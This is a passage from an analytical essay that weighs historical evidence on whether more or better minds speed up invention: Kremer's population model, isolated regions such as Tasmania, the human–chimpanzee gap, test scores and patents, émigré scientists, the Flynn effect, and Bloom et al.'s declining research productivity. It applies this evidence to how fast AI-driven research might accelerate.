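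The model predicts the Industrial Revolution poorly. Roodman fitted it to the data up to each date and compared its forecasts with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was too sudden to fit a smooth curve, and it has recently been too slow and steady. Roodman grants that acceleration may come in episodes, and that all of them may be in the past. He reads the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast.

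Even if growth sped up in separate episodes, another acceleration would still be possible. Hanson projected from the earlier jumps in growth rate that the economy might double in days or weeks after the next one, but two or three jumps are little evidence for predicting another.

The dispute over the data also affects what we can infer about λ from history. If population growth rises in proportion to population, Kremer's equations require λ to be at least 1, meaning that duplicated work does not reduce what extra minds contribute. If it rises with population to the power of 0.55, λ could be as low as 0.55. Roodman's fit cannot isolate the effect of extra minds, because a larger economy has more tools, schooling and capital as well as more people.

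### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares five parts of the world that had almost no contact with each other for thousands of years, so it does not depend on growth rates in antiquity. They were separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. The table shows the five regions around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

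| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | agriculture, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles |
| Flinders Island | far smaller than Tasmania | 0 | inhabitants had died out |

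The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculated that the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because chance is not the only alternative explanation. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates, any of which could have produced the same ranking. Kremer's model was only partly successful at predicting actual population densities. It correctly implied that Australia and Tasmania would remain almost as thinly populated as they began. But once he fitted it to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated figure. It also required assuming that each person was about six times as inventive as the world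 population data had suggested. Kremer attributed some of the discrepancy to poor data and to the assumption that ideas spread instantly within each region.

Tasmania is the most interesting case because its people lost technology as well as inventing slowly. Archaeological finds show that they once made bone tools but later lost the skill. They did probably invent a crude boat about 4,000 years ago. The geographer Jared Diamond attributed the island's simple technology to its small population, which was between 1,200 and 5,000 when Europeans arrived.

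Low numbers could have this effect because a craft disappears if all its masters die without a competent pupil. If each master has an even chance of doing so, a craft with three masters has a one in eight chance of disappearing in each generation, while a craft with twenty has a chance of about one in a million. A small society would therefore lose crafts more often and have to reinvent them. Still, evidence from a single island is not enough to establish that this is what happened, since people also give up tools they no longer need.

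To the extent that small populations fell behind because they forgot things, their history has little bearing on AI, which can store knowledge in computer files instead of relying on people to learn it and pass it on. The relevant evidence concerns how fast people invent new things, and the Tasmanian case mixes this with the loss of existing knowledge.

### Contact, income and institutions

The isolated regions are informative only because they were isolated. Elsewhere, a country's own population is a poor predictor of its technology. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer. Belgians had not invented most of what they used, but they could draw on the inventions of at least as many people as the Zaireans could, and they had the education and institutions to use those inventions.

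After the sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, Britain fell behind. Immigrants brought agriculture around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. The number of people whose ideas could reach Britain explains both the decline and the later advances better than the number living there, so the population that matters for invention is the whole connected group.

If a population grows for some reason other than better technology, each person has less land and therefore less income, and poorer people may invent less. Kremer raised this himself, with China and India in mind. He calculated that population growth would reduce total invention only if inventiveness per person rose faster than the cube of income, again assuming that land accounts for a third of output. Inventiveness probably doesn't depend that strongly on income, so a larger population probably still produces more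 invention in total, but the increase is less than proportional.

Kremer accepted that institutions may matter more than population when one compares countries, or follows a single country for a short time. His argument assumes that institutions vary independently of population, so that their effects average out over thousands of years. A takeoff lasting a few years would be too short for this, so the institutions of one or two AI companies, and how well they use their researchers, could matter as much as how many researchers they run.

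### Many people and many copies

The population evidence makes it likely that larger connected groups invent more, but it gives only a loose idea of how much more. It also concerns groups of different people. Kremer writes that a larger population has proportionally more people "lucky or smart enough" to come up with new ideas. Making more copies of one AI system adds chances to get lucky, but it doesn't widen the range of talent.

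If only one person in a million has the right mind to solve a problem, a population of ten million will contain about ten people who can solve it. Ten million copies of one AI system might all be able to solve it, or none might. If the problem instead requires testing ten million chemical compounds, the copies are as good as ten million people. Most research falls between these extremes.

AI copies on the same network can share a result in seconds, whereas early inventions could take centuries to cross a continent. If connection mattered as much as the isolated regions and ancient Britain suggest, a million well-connected copies might achieve more than a million scattered farmers did. But people in the past lived in different places, with different crops, materials and problems, so they tried different things, and copies of one system might vary less in what they try.

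In Kremer's model, growth could accelerate even though land was fixed, because people needed land only to grow food, not to invent. AI systems that do research, by contrast, need chips both to run and to invent. Companies could recover some of the variety of a human population by training many different systems, but that would leave fewer chips to run them.

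## Brain size, ability and schooling

Population history concerns the number of minds, so we need other evidence about their quality. Many arguments for a fast takeoff start from the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, the largest we can observe.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, but only humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes this as evidence that improving a mind can bring enormous gains. Natural selection made these improvements very inefficiently. By the standard formulas, a new gene that raises its carriers' reproductive success by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it needs about 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years, to take over a population of half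 a million. Researchers can plan ahead and combine ideas at will, so Yudkowsky expects them to improve minds much faster.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that later improvements to the brain were harder than earlier ones. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from Australopithecus, an ape-like ancestor that walked upright, to Homo erectus, and another 1.8 million to get from Homo erectus to modern humans. If returns had diminished steeply, the later stage should have taken much longer. He concedes that nobody can say whether the brain improved equally in the two stages. He relies instead on the overall record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, which seems to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

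Yudkowsky's better argument starts from the fact that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A mutation might let a slightly smaller brain do the same thinking. If more thinking had been of little use, our ancestors would have evolved smaller brains and needed less food. Their brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy. This seems right, but the benefit was in surviving and having children, which is very different from inventing things. Yudkowsky himself admits that we can infer very little from the argument about how large the returns were.

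The main objection is that the Moon landing took more than one brain. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes the gap between humans and chimps to two abilities that only humans have, symbolic language and the ability to build on earlier generations' technology. Both developed mostly after early humans appeared, through culture as much as biology. He calls them zero-to-one steps. A species can go from having no science to having some only once, and later improvements are unlikely to make as much difference.

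The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that learning from others is the main human advantage. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) supports this with an experiment in which 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees took the same set of tests. Both groups succeeded about 68% of the time on tasks about space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children succeeded 74% of the time and the chimpanzees 36%. The results show that the advantage in social learning appears early. Toddlers' brains are still developing, so the test does not rule out that adult humans reason better than apes.

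Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) draws on work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to explain why a small improvement in copying can have large effects. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong, compared with about twenty at 95%. Knowledge that lasts twice as long gives people twice as long to improve it. This fits Robin Hanson's reading of the research in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that language and cultural evolution came from several modest changes to the brain, without any clear difference in its architecture.

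Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the dispute over Kremer's data, explains the gap differently. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he points out that natural selection among chimpanzees hardly favoured skill at technology or at accumulating knowledge. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both, and progress was quick once selection began to favour such changes. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning. They should therefore find the easy gains along the way, and the usefulness of AI should rise without a sudden leap. (Christiano's version of gradual progress would still be very fast by ordinary standards.)

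Ngo calls this plausible but far from fully convincing, because developers overlook things too. Most of the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticized them. He gave only a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. An overlooked idea could also have a bigger effect if someone finds it late, when much more computing power is available.

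Yudkowsky considers the one-time-gain objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He accepts that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has already crossed all the important ones. A group that could copy finished skills from one mind to another might gain much more from sharing knowledge than people do through speech and writing. His reply shows that further thresholds are possible, but not that crossing them would bring gains as large as the first ones did. Yudkowsky also grants that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

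### What the timing shows

If better brains alone drove technology, invention should have sped up when brains improved. Some human skulls from about 300,000 years ago already held brains of modern size. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) finds that brain shape reached its modern form later, between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. Sustained rapid technological change began less than 300 years ago, in the last thousandth of the time since brains reached their present size.

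Brains may even have shrunk in the meantime, but researchers disagree. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva et al., 2021) analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago. It suggested that brains shrank because people had come to rely more on knowledge held by the group. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no decrease at any time since our species appeared. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, which left few from the period that mattered. The argument from timing does not depend on who is right, because even a constant brain size cannot explain why technology sped up.

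Smaller genetic changes may have continued. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after agriculture began, but much of that change may have affected digestion and skin colour. Changes in population, writing, tools and institutions seem much more likely than genetic changes to explain innovation over the last few thousand years.

Yet chimpanzees had those 300,000 years too and accumulated almost nothing. The most natural reading is that a certain level of ability made accumulation possible, and other factors then determined its speed. Neither the chimpanzee comparison nor the long delay shows whether minds somewhat better than ours would invent much faster, because no population of such minds has ever existed.

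Part of the disagreement arises because "intelligence" can mean either what one mind can do or the ability to achieve goals by any means, including tools and other people. People who think individual ability is the main limit on technology will expect progress to explode once machines surpass humans, while those who see it as one limit among many, alongside instruments, energy and factories, will expect progress to continue much as before. Vinding leans towards the second view and attributes human progress to networks of brains and the things they built. His account fits the historical record, but that record doesn't show which limit matters most in AI research now, where the tools are mostly software that more able minds could improve directly.

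In *How is this not a surface analogy?*, an exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson noted that early humans could not pass their better brains on to chimpanzees. Human innovations, however, spread by imitation, so whoever has them first gets a smaller lead. This is a reason to doubt that one AI company would leave all the others behind, but ideas that spread quickly could make the whole industry progress faster.

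### Differences between people

Differences in ability between people are much smaller than those between species, but easier to study. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and intelligence test scores. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) reviewed many studies and put it at 0.24. These figures imply that brain size accounts for only 6% to 9% of the variation in scores, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme ability, did not need a brain even twice the normal size.

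Even so, human skill varies widely in some fields. Vinding uses chess to argue against the common idea that the dullest person and Einstein are close together on any sensible scale of intelligence. Computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. On the usual rating scale, a young beginner scores around 300, the best human ever reached 2882, and Vinding cites an estimate of about 3600 for perfect play. By that estimate, the gap between the beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play.

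The last comparison doesn't carry over well to research. Chess ratings depend on how often players beat each other, and very strong players draw most of their games, so their ratings have little room to rise. No similar rule limits how much better an experiment or algorithm can be. But as in chess, AI could take a long time to pass through the human range in research, even if systems at the upper end of that range are far more useful than those at the lower end.

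Chess also provides a test of whether more players can make up for less skill. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky observes that the group played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Kasparov had been reading the group's discussions, and Yudkowsky later noted that this substantially weakens the evidence. The group could not give its best player's skill to everyone else, whereas an AI company can run thousands of copies of its best system.

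### Test scores and later discoveries

Several studies have compared people's early test scores with their later discoveries. Most Finnish men do military service and take a reasoning test when they enter. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched these scores to patent records and data on the men's parents. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and the score mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. Sons of richer parents also invented more often, but most of this advantage disappeared among men with similar scores and similarly educated parents.

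Men who score well may simply come from families that encourage invention, so the researchers also compared brothers close in age. The brother with the higher score was still more likely to invent. This rules out most explanations based on the family as a whole, although brothers can differ in health, interests or schooling. The researchers also found that the likelihood of inventing rose more with score among men whose fathers had high incomes. Some able men from poorer families therefore probably could have invented but didn't.

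The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have studied people with much rarer ability. Their project gave American children a university entrance test by age 13, because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate the best from the very good. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014), Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university.

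These totals are far higher than one would expect from 1,650 ordinary people, but children who do well on such a test also tend to have ambitious parents and good schools. Differences within the top 1% are more informative. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 of these children for more than 25 years and compared people who had reached the same level of degree. Whether they had a doctorate or only a bachelor's or master's degree, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The advantage of high scorers is therefore not just that they get into university. The result also counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above some level.

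Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, found the same at an even higher level. They traced 2,272 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point scored, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. At that rate, a ten-point advantage would correspond to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Ability seems to affect the importance of a mathematician's work more than its quantity.

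The Olympiad data also show that talent can go unused. Contestants from low-income countries later published about a third less than rich-country contestants with the same scores, and received less than half as many citations. If the scores measure ability equally well everywhere, much of the difference must come from opportunity. Some contestants from poorer countries may also have chosen other, better-paid careers.

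All of these studies measure individual success, which can differ greatly from a person's contribution to total progress. Suppose two chemists find the same compound a month apart. The faster one gets the patent and the slower one gets nothing, so a study of individuals would show a huge return to ability. Without the faster chemist, the world would have had the compound only a month later. A high-scoring mathematician may likewise prove theorems that others would soon have proved, or take a university post in which someone else would have done nearly as well. To find out how ability affects total progress, researchers need to look at what happens when talented people arrive or leave.

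### When talent or schooling moves

One way to do this is to study natural experiments, which are events that change where talented people work, or who gets an education, for reasons mostly unrelated to how productive those people would have been anyway.

Finland opened three new technical universities in the decades after the Second World War, so many young people had one much closer to home. In *Education and Invention*, Toivanen and Väänänen (2016) used distance to the nearest technical university to separate the effect of an engineering degree from the effect of being the kind of person who gets one. People who became engineers because they lived nearby went on to patent more. Toivanen and Väänänen estimate that the new universities increased Finnish inventors' US patents by 20%. This is good evidence that schooling can turn people into inventors, but it does not show that the world's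 stock of inventions grew by as much, since foreign firms might otherwise have made some of them.

A similar change in Italy had more complicated results. In 1961, the government opened university courses in science and engineering to graduates of technical high schools. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, followed the students who benefited. The degrees changed what they invented and helped some of them reach senior positions involved in innovation. But some of the best students used their degrees to enter professions in which people rarely patent anything, so more education does not always lead to more invention.

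The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists provides the clearest example of talent moving between countries. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared the fields of chemists who fled to the United States with those of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they reached America, and still found a substantial increase.

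The extra patents came mainly from people who were new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors who already worked in those fields did not become more productive. A few very able people therefore seem to have changed what many others worked on, a benefit that would not appear in the émigrés' own patent counts. But some of the newcomers must have left other fields, and what they would have invented there has to be subtracted from the gain.

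*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings on German university science departments, using the Nazi dismissals and Allied bombing. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was still visible in 1980. When it lost 10% of its buildings, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Losing outstanding scientists did the most harm.

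This is some of the strongest evidence that the quality of researchers matters, and that equipment does not always limit research more than people do. But a university can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, while a science that depends on a particular machine may have to stop without it. The effect of losing a tenth of the scientists is also weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred times more. And Germany's loss of output overstates the world's loss, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad.

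The collapse of the Soviet Union brought many excellent mathematicians to the West, with less favourable results for those already there. Soviet mathematicians had worked in partial isolation and were especially strong in certain fields. More than a thousand emigrated, many to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not.

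The Americans in the overlapping fields published less after the Soviet émigrés arrived. They became more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write exceptionally influential papers. The émigrés' own publications made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much. University posts and journal pages were limited, so the newcomers largely displaced those already there.

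Publications may be a poor measure of progress here. If a journal prints forty papers a year, better mathematicians can improve the papers but not increase their number. Still, academic mathematics had a nearly fixed number of jobs, whereas industrial chemistry could take in more people and nothing capped the number of patents. That difference probably matters when comparing this case with that of the German chemists.

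AI researchers would compete for chips rather than professorships. A company that adopts a better system will presumably give it an older system's chips. The older system's work would then be lost, as much of the displaced Americans' work was, so progress should speed up only by the difference in quality between the two systems. If chips for experiments are the scarce input, even a much better system may contribute mostly by choosing better experiments.

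### A century of rising test scores

National average IQ scores rose over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found that general IQ scores rose at a rate of about 28 points a century between 1909 and 2013. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 on the IQ scale.

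If everyone's score had risen by 28 points, about one person in eight would now reach the level that only one in 740 reached at the beginning. Taken at face value, this would mean that the number of highly able people had grown nearly a hundredfold, even without population growth. Productivity growth in the leading economies did not rise to match, which would be hard to explain if test scores measured what makes inventors productive and if ability had a strong effect on total progress.

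But the scores probably exaggerate the change in ability. Pietschnig and Voracek found that people improved about twice as fast on unfamiliar abstract problems as on tests of acquired knowledge. People get better at abstract puzzles when they spend more time in school and in jobs that involve symbols. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimates that each extra year of schooling raises test scores by one to five points. Some of the rise in scores may be a real improvement in thinking, but it's hard to believe that one person in eight is now as intelligent as a leading scientist of 1910.

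Average scores can also rise without many more people scoring at the top. Teasdale and Owen (1989) found that Danish conscripts' scores had risen mainly at the lower end, while the share of very high scorers stayed about the same. Wai and Putallaz (2011) found gains among the top 5% of American pupils, so the pattern may vary by country. If research depends mostly on exceptional people, the Danish rise would have had little effect on invention, even if it reflected a real gain in ability.

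Problems became harder over the same century, as falling research productivity shows, so productivity growth might have slowed instead of staying steady without the gains in ability. The comparison also doesn't account for the decades between childhood tests and adult research, or for the fact that most test-takers never did research.

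## Research effort and research results since the 1930s

If problems get harder, the same amount of research should yield less and less progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this for the whole United States economy and for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. In nearly every case, research effort had risen steeply while progress had kept to its old pace or slowed. (The Jones among them is Charles Jones, whose growth model predicts this pattern.)

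### How to count research

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing total research spending by the average wage of men with at least four years of college, rather than by counting people with research jobs. If that wage is $50,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 200 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment. Dividing by wages keeps rising pay from counting as rising effort. It should also adjust for ability, since a less able researcher presumably earns less and so adds less to the total.

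Economists usually measure research results by a growth rate, such as the annual percentage increase in chip density. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers once produced 2% growth a year and it now takes 2,000 to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model, it would have stayed the same.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measured research results across the US economy by growth in total factor productivity. They measured research effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, films, music and books. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell from 1.8% to 1.0% a year, so a unit of effort produced about one forty-first as much growth as before. At that rate, the United States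 has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

National totals cannot show whether the extra researchers have spread out over more products, as Young argues, so Bloom and colleagues studied narrow fields in which the product stays much the same. The table gives some of their figures and the r that each implies if researchers never duplicate each other's work (a λ of 1).

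| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.14 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 0.16 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 0.4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.15 |
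| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. To find out what this took, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 firms that make chip-making equipment. The 18-fold rise depends on which spending one includes, but their other industry-wide totals still give between 8 and 26. (For Intel alone the figure is 347, because in 1971 the company was tiny and did 0.4% of the industry's research.)

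The crop figures in the table cover only research on better seeds. Including research on protecting crops from weeds and pests makes the rise in effort smaller, a factor of five for corn and seven for soybeans. It also makes cotton an exception, because cotton's research productivity then rises by 1.3% a year.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured results by the number of new drugs approved or the years of life saved, so there is no percentage growth rate from which to calculate r. For each published clinical trial on cancer, they found more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Productivity had risen, however, between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Research in some fields may get easier before it gets harder, so a high return in a young field may not last.

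The evidence from firms is broader but less reliable. Among 469 listed companies with data for three decades, research effort rose almost fourfold and sales growth per unit of effort fell ninefold, with declines at 88% of the firms. But a company's sales also depend on its competitors and marketing, and the sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. Including those decades, with growth counted as 1%, still gives an eightfold fall.

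Together, these cases count against Young's explanation. Returns within a single crop are mostly lower than in the economy as a whole, but if he were right, they would be higher. Chips have a much higher r, but even for chips, a constant research staff could not have sustained constant percentage growth.

### What a return of one third means

For the US economy, the calculation of r is short. Effort grew by 4.3% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.5%, and 1.5 divided by 4.3 is 0.35, or about one third. In other words, four and a half doublings of research effort came with just over one and a half doublings of technology. (The 0.3 in the table is slightly lower because it allows for the slowdown in productivity growth.)

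Effort rose 23-fold and growth did not rise, but the effect of the added research should be measured against the growth there would have been without it. If λ is 1 and β is 3, r is one third. If effort had stayed at its 1930s level, annual growth would then have fallen from 1.5% to less than 0.4% by the 2000s, and technology would have improved by about 60% instead of tripling. Under these assumptions, the extra researchers produced most of the progress.

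It is very hard to believe that technology advances by 1.5% a year no matter what anyone does, even though the two growth rates are compatible with that. Nobody thinks chips would have shrunk without engineers, and American patenting rose in the fields where chemists expelled from Germany had worked.

With the same λ and β, if research effort stopped growing today, growth would halve within about 22 years and halve again over the next 45 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in effort may already have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity.

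If effort instead rose a hundredfold and stayed there, technology would eventually be 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (4.6 is the cube root of 100). At 1.5% a year, that much progress takes about a century. So even if r is one third, a huge increase in the workforce could produce a huge gain, but repeating that gain would take another hundredfold increase in effort.

The r of 5 for chips would be more than enough for acceleration in a field whose progress supplied its own researchers at the same rate. Returns differ so much between fields that the average for the economy is weak evidence about returns in AI research, which have to be measured separately.

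### Whether percentages are the right yardstick

The most thorough attack on these findings is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), by the writer Alexey Guzey and four co-authors. They argue that whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what one means by an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, chip researchers became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because the yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger at the end of that period.

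Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between cases. Bloom and colleagues measure gains in life expectancy in years, because it has risen in a straight line, but they measure gains in crop yields in percentages, although yields have risen in a straight line too.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because exponential growth underlies the long rise in living standards. They added that if exponentially growing effort produces only straight-line progress, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. This reply seems right, but it defends a narrower claim than their paper's title, as they had partly conceded in the paper. Few dispute the narrower claim. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review published by the OECD, Clancy found "considerable consensus about what the data show".

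Percentages are also what matters for takeoff, but one cannot compare r across fields without knowing how valuable a doubling is in each. Halving the width of transistors quadruples chip density, so measuring chip progress by width instead of density would halve the measured growth rate of technology and lower r from 5 to 2.5, even though the chips would be the same.

A more damaging objection to total factor productivity, the measure of economy-wide technology, is that something other than invention must drive much of the change in it. US productivity on this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, as Guzey and colleagues point out, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although Italian technology is very unlikely to have got worse over that period. The measure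 also misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia, which replaced encyclopaedias that people used to pay for.

This makes an r of one third very uncertain. If technology actually improved at 3% a year, twice the measured rate, r would be about 0.7. An r of 1 would require improvement of 4.3% a year, in which case almost two thirds of progress would be missing from the official figures. But productivity growth also includes gains that don't come from research, such as those from workers moving to better-run firms, and removing them would lower r.

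### Whether effort really grew that much

An estimate of r can also be wrong because research effort was mismeasured. Guzey and colleagues describe four adjustments that together would eliminate the 18-fold rise in chip research. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to eightfold, as Bloom and colleagues had already calculated. If half of that research now goes into products such as sensors and solar cells, for which transistor density hardly matters, the rise is fourfold. The loss of talented people to software companies could cancel the remaining rise, and growing bureaucracy in ageing firms could mean that effective research effort fell.

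The last three numbers are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. But the second adjustment has some support. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia accounted for 102,000 of the researchers counted as working on Moore's law in 2014, although all three design chips and leave the manufacturing to other companies. If effort had risen fourfold rather than 18-fold, r for chips would be about 11.

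Leaving out computing power has the opposite effect. As Guzey and colleagues note, a modern chip factory could not exist without computers. But computing power became so cheap that research spending barely reflects how much more of it engineers now use. Counting it as part of the thinking behind chip design gives a larger rise in effort and a lower r.

Weeds and pests evolve resistance to the chemicals that farmers use, so crop yields would fall if research stopped. Some researchers work only to prevent these losses, so growth in yields understates what research achieves. AI research has no obvious equivalent of weeds, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions about AI from the very low returns for corn and wheat.

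The most general doubt is that dividing spending by wages adjusts for researchers' ability only if pay reflects talent, and often it does not. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average male graduate earned $20,516. Guzey and colleagues imagine an industry that replaces ten geniuses with a thousand ordinary researchers at a fifth of the pay. Spending rises 20-fold, so problems seem to have become 20 times harder, even though only the researchers have changed.

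The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that as the American research workforce expands, it draws in people with less aptitude for research, so true effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If, for example, effort adjusted for ability had grown by 2.2% a year instead of 4.3%, the economy's r would be about 0.7, twice the usual estimate but still below 1.

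Adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability in this way, because the millionth copy would be as able as the first. To the extent that falling average ability explains the historical record, that record makes extra AI researchers look less useful than they would be.

### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each

Even if growth per researcher has fallen, researchers may still be finding as many ideas as before. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examined the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth, using 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents did not account for.

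If this is right, much of the fall in research productivity comes from problems elsewhere in the economy, and the economy-wide r understates the effect of research effort on invention. The argument's weak point is its use of patent counts, since firms may patent smaller advances than they used to, or patent defensively to keep competitors out. An earlier version of the paper partly addresses this concern, because it found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting either. But older research that Zvi Griliches reviewed in 1994 found that patents per dollar of research spending were falling, so the trend may depend on the period and on how one measures research.

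For a software intelligence explosion, the step from research to ideas matters more than the growth of ordinary firms, because an AI company can use a better algorithm without waiting for the rest of the economy.

### Disruptive papers

Citations offer a way to judge ideas without relying on patent counts or productivity statistics. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. It scores low if they cite both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

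The number of highly disruptive works, however, stayed about the same, even though many more people were doing research. This looks like the pattern for chips, where growing effort produces important results at a constant rate.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) attributes the decline to faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, nobody can cite the paper together with its references, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Such records are more common among older papers, often because the database missed references that the papers contained. Once Holst and colleagues accounted for these records, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that excluding papers without references still leaves a decline.

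Until someone settles this, the scores add little to the case that ideas are getting harder to find. Even then, no one could estimate r from them, because a disruption score is not a growth rate.

### Why history does not separate λ from β

All the estimates of r above come from periods in which effort and technology rose together, so they don't determine λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on the right value, and that duplication might be worse if a country tried to double its research within a year rather than gradually.

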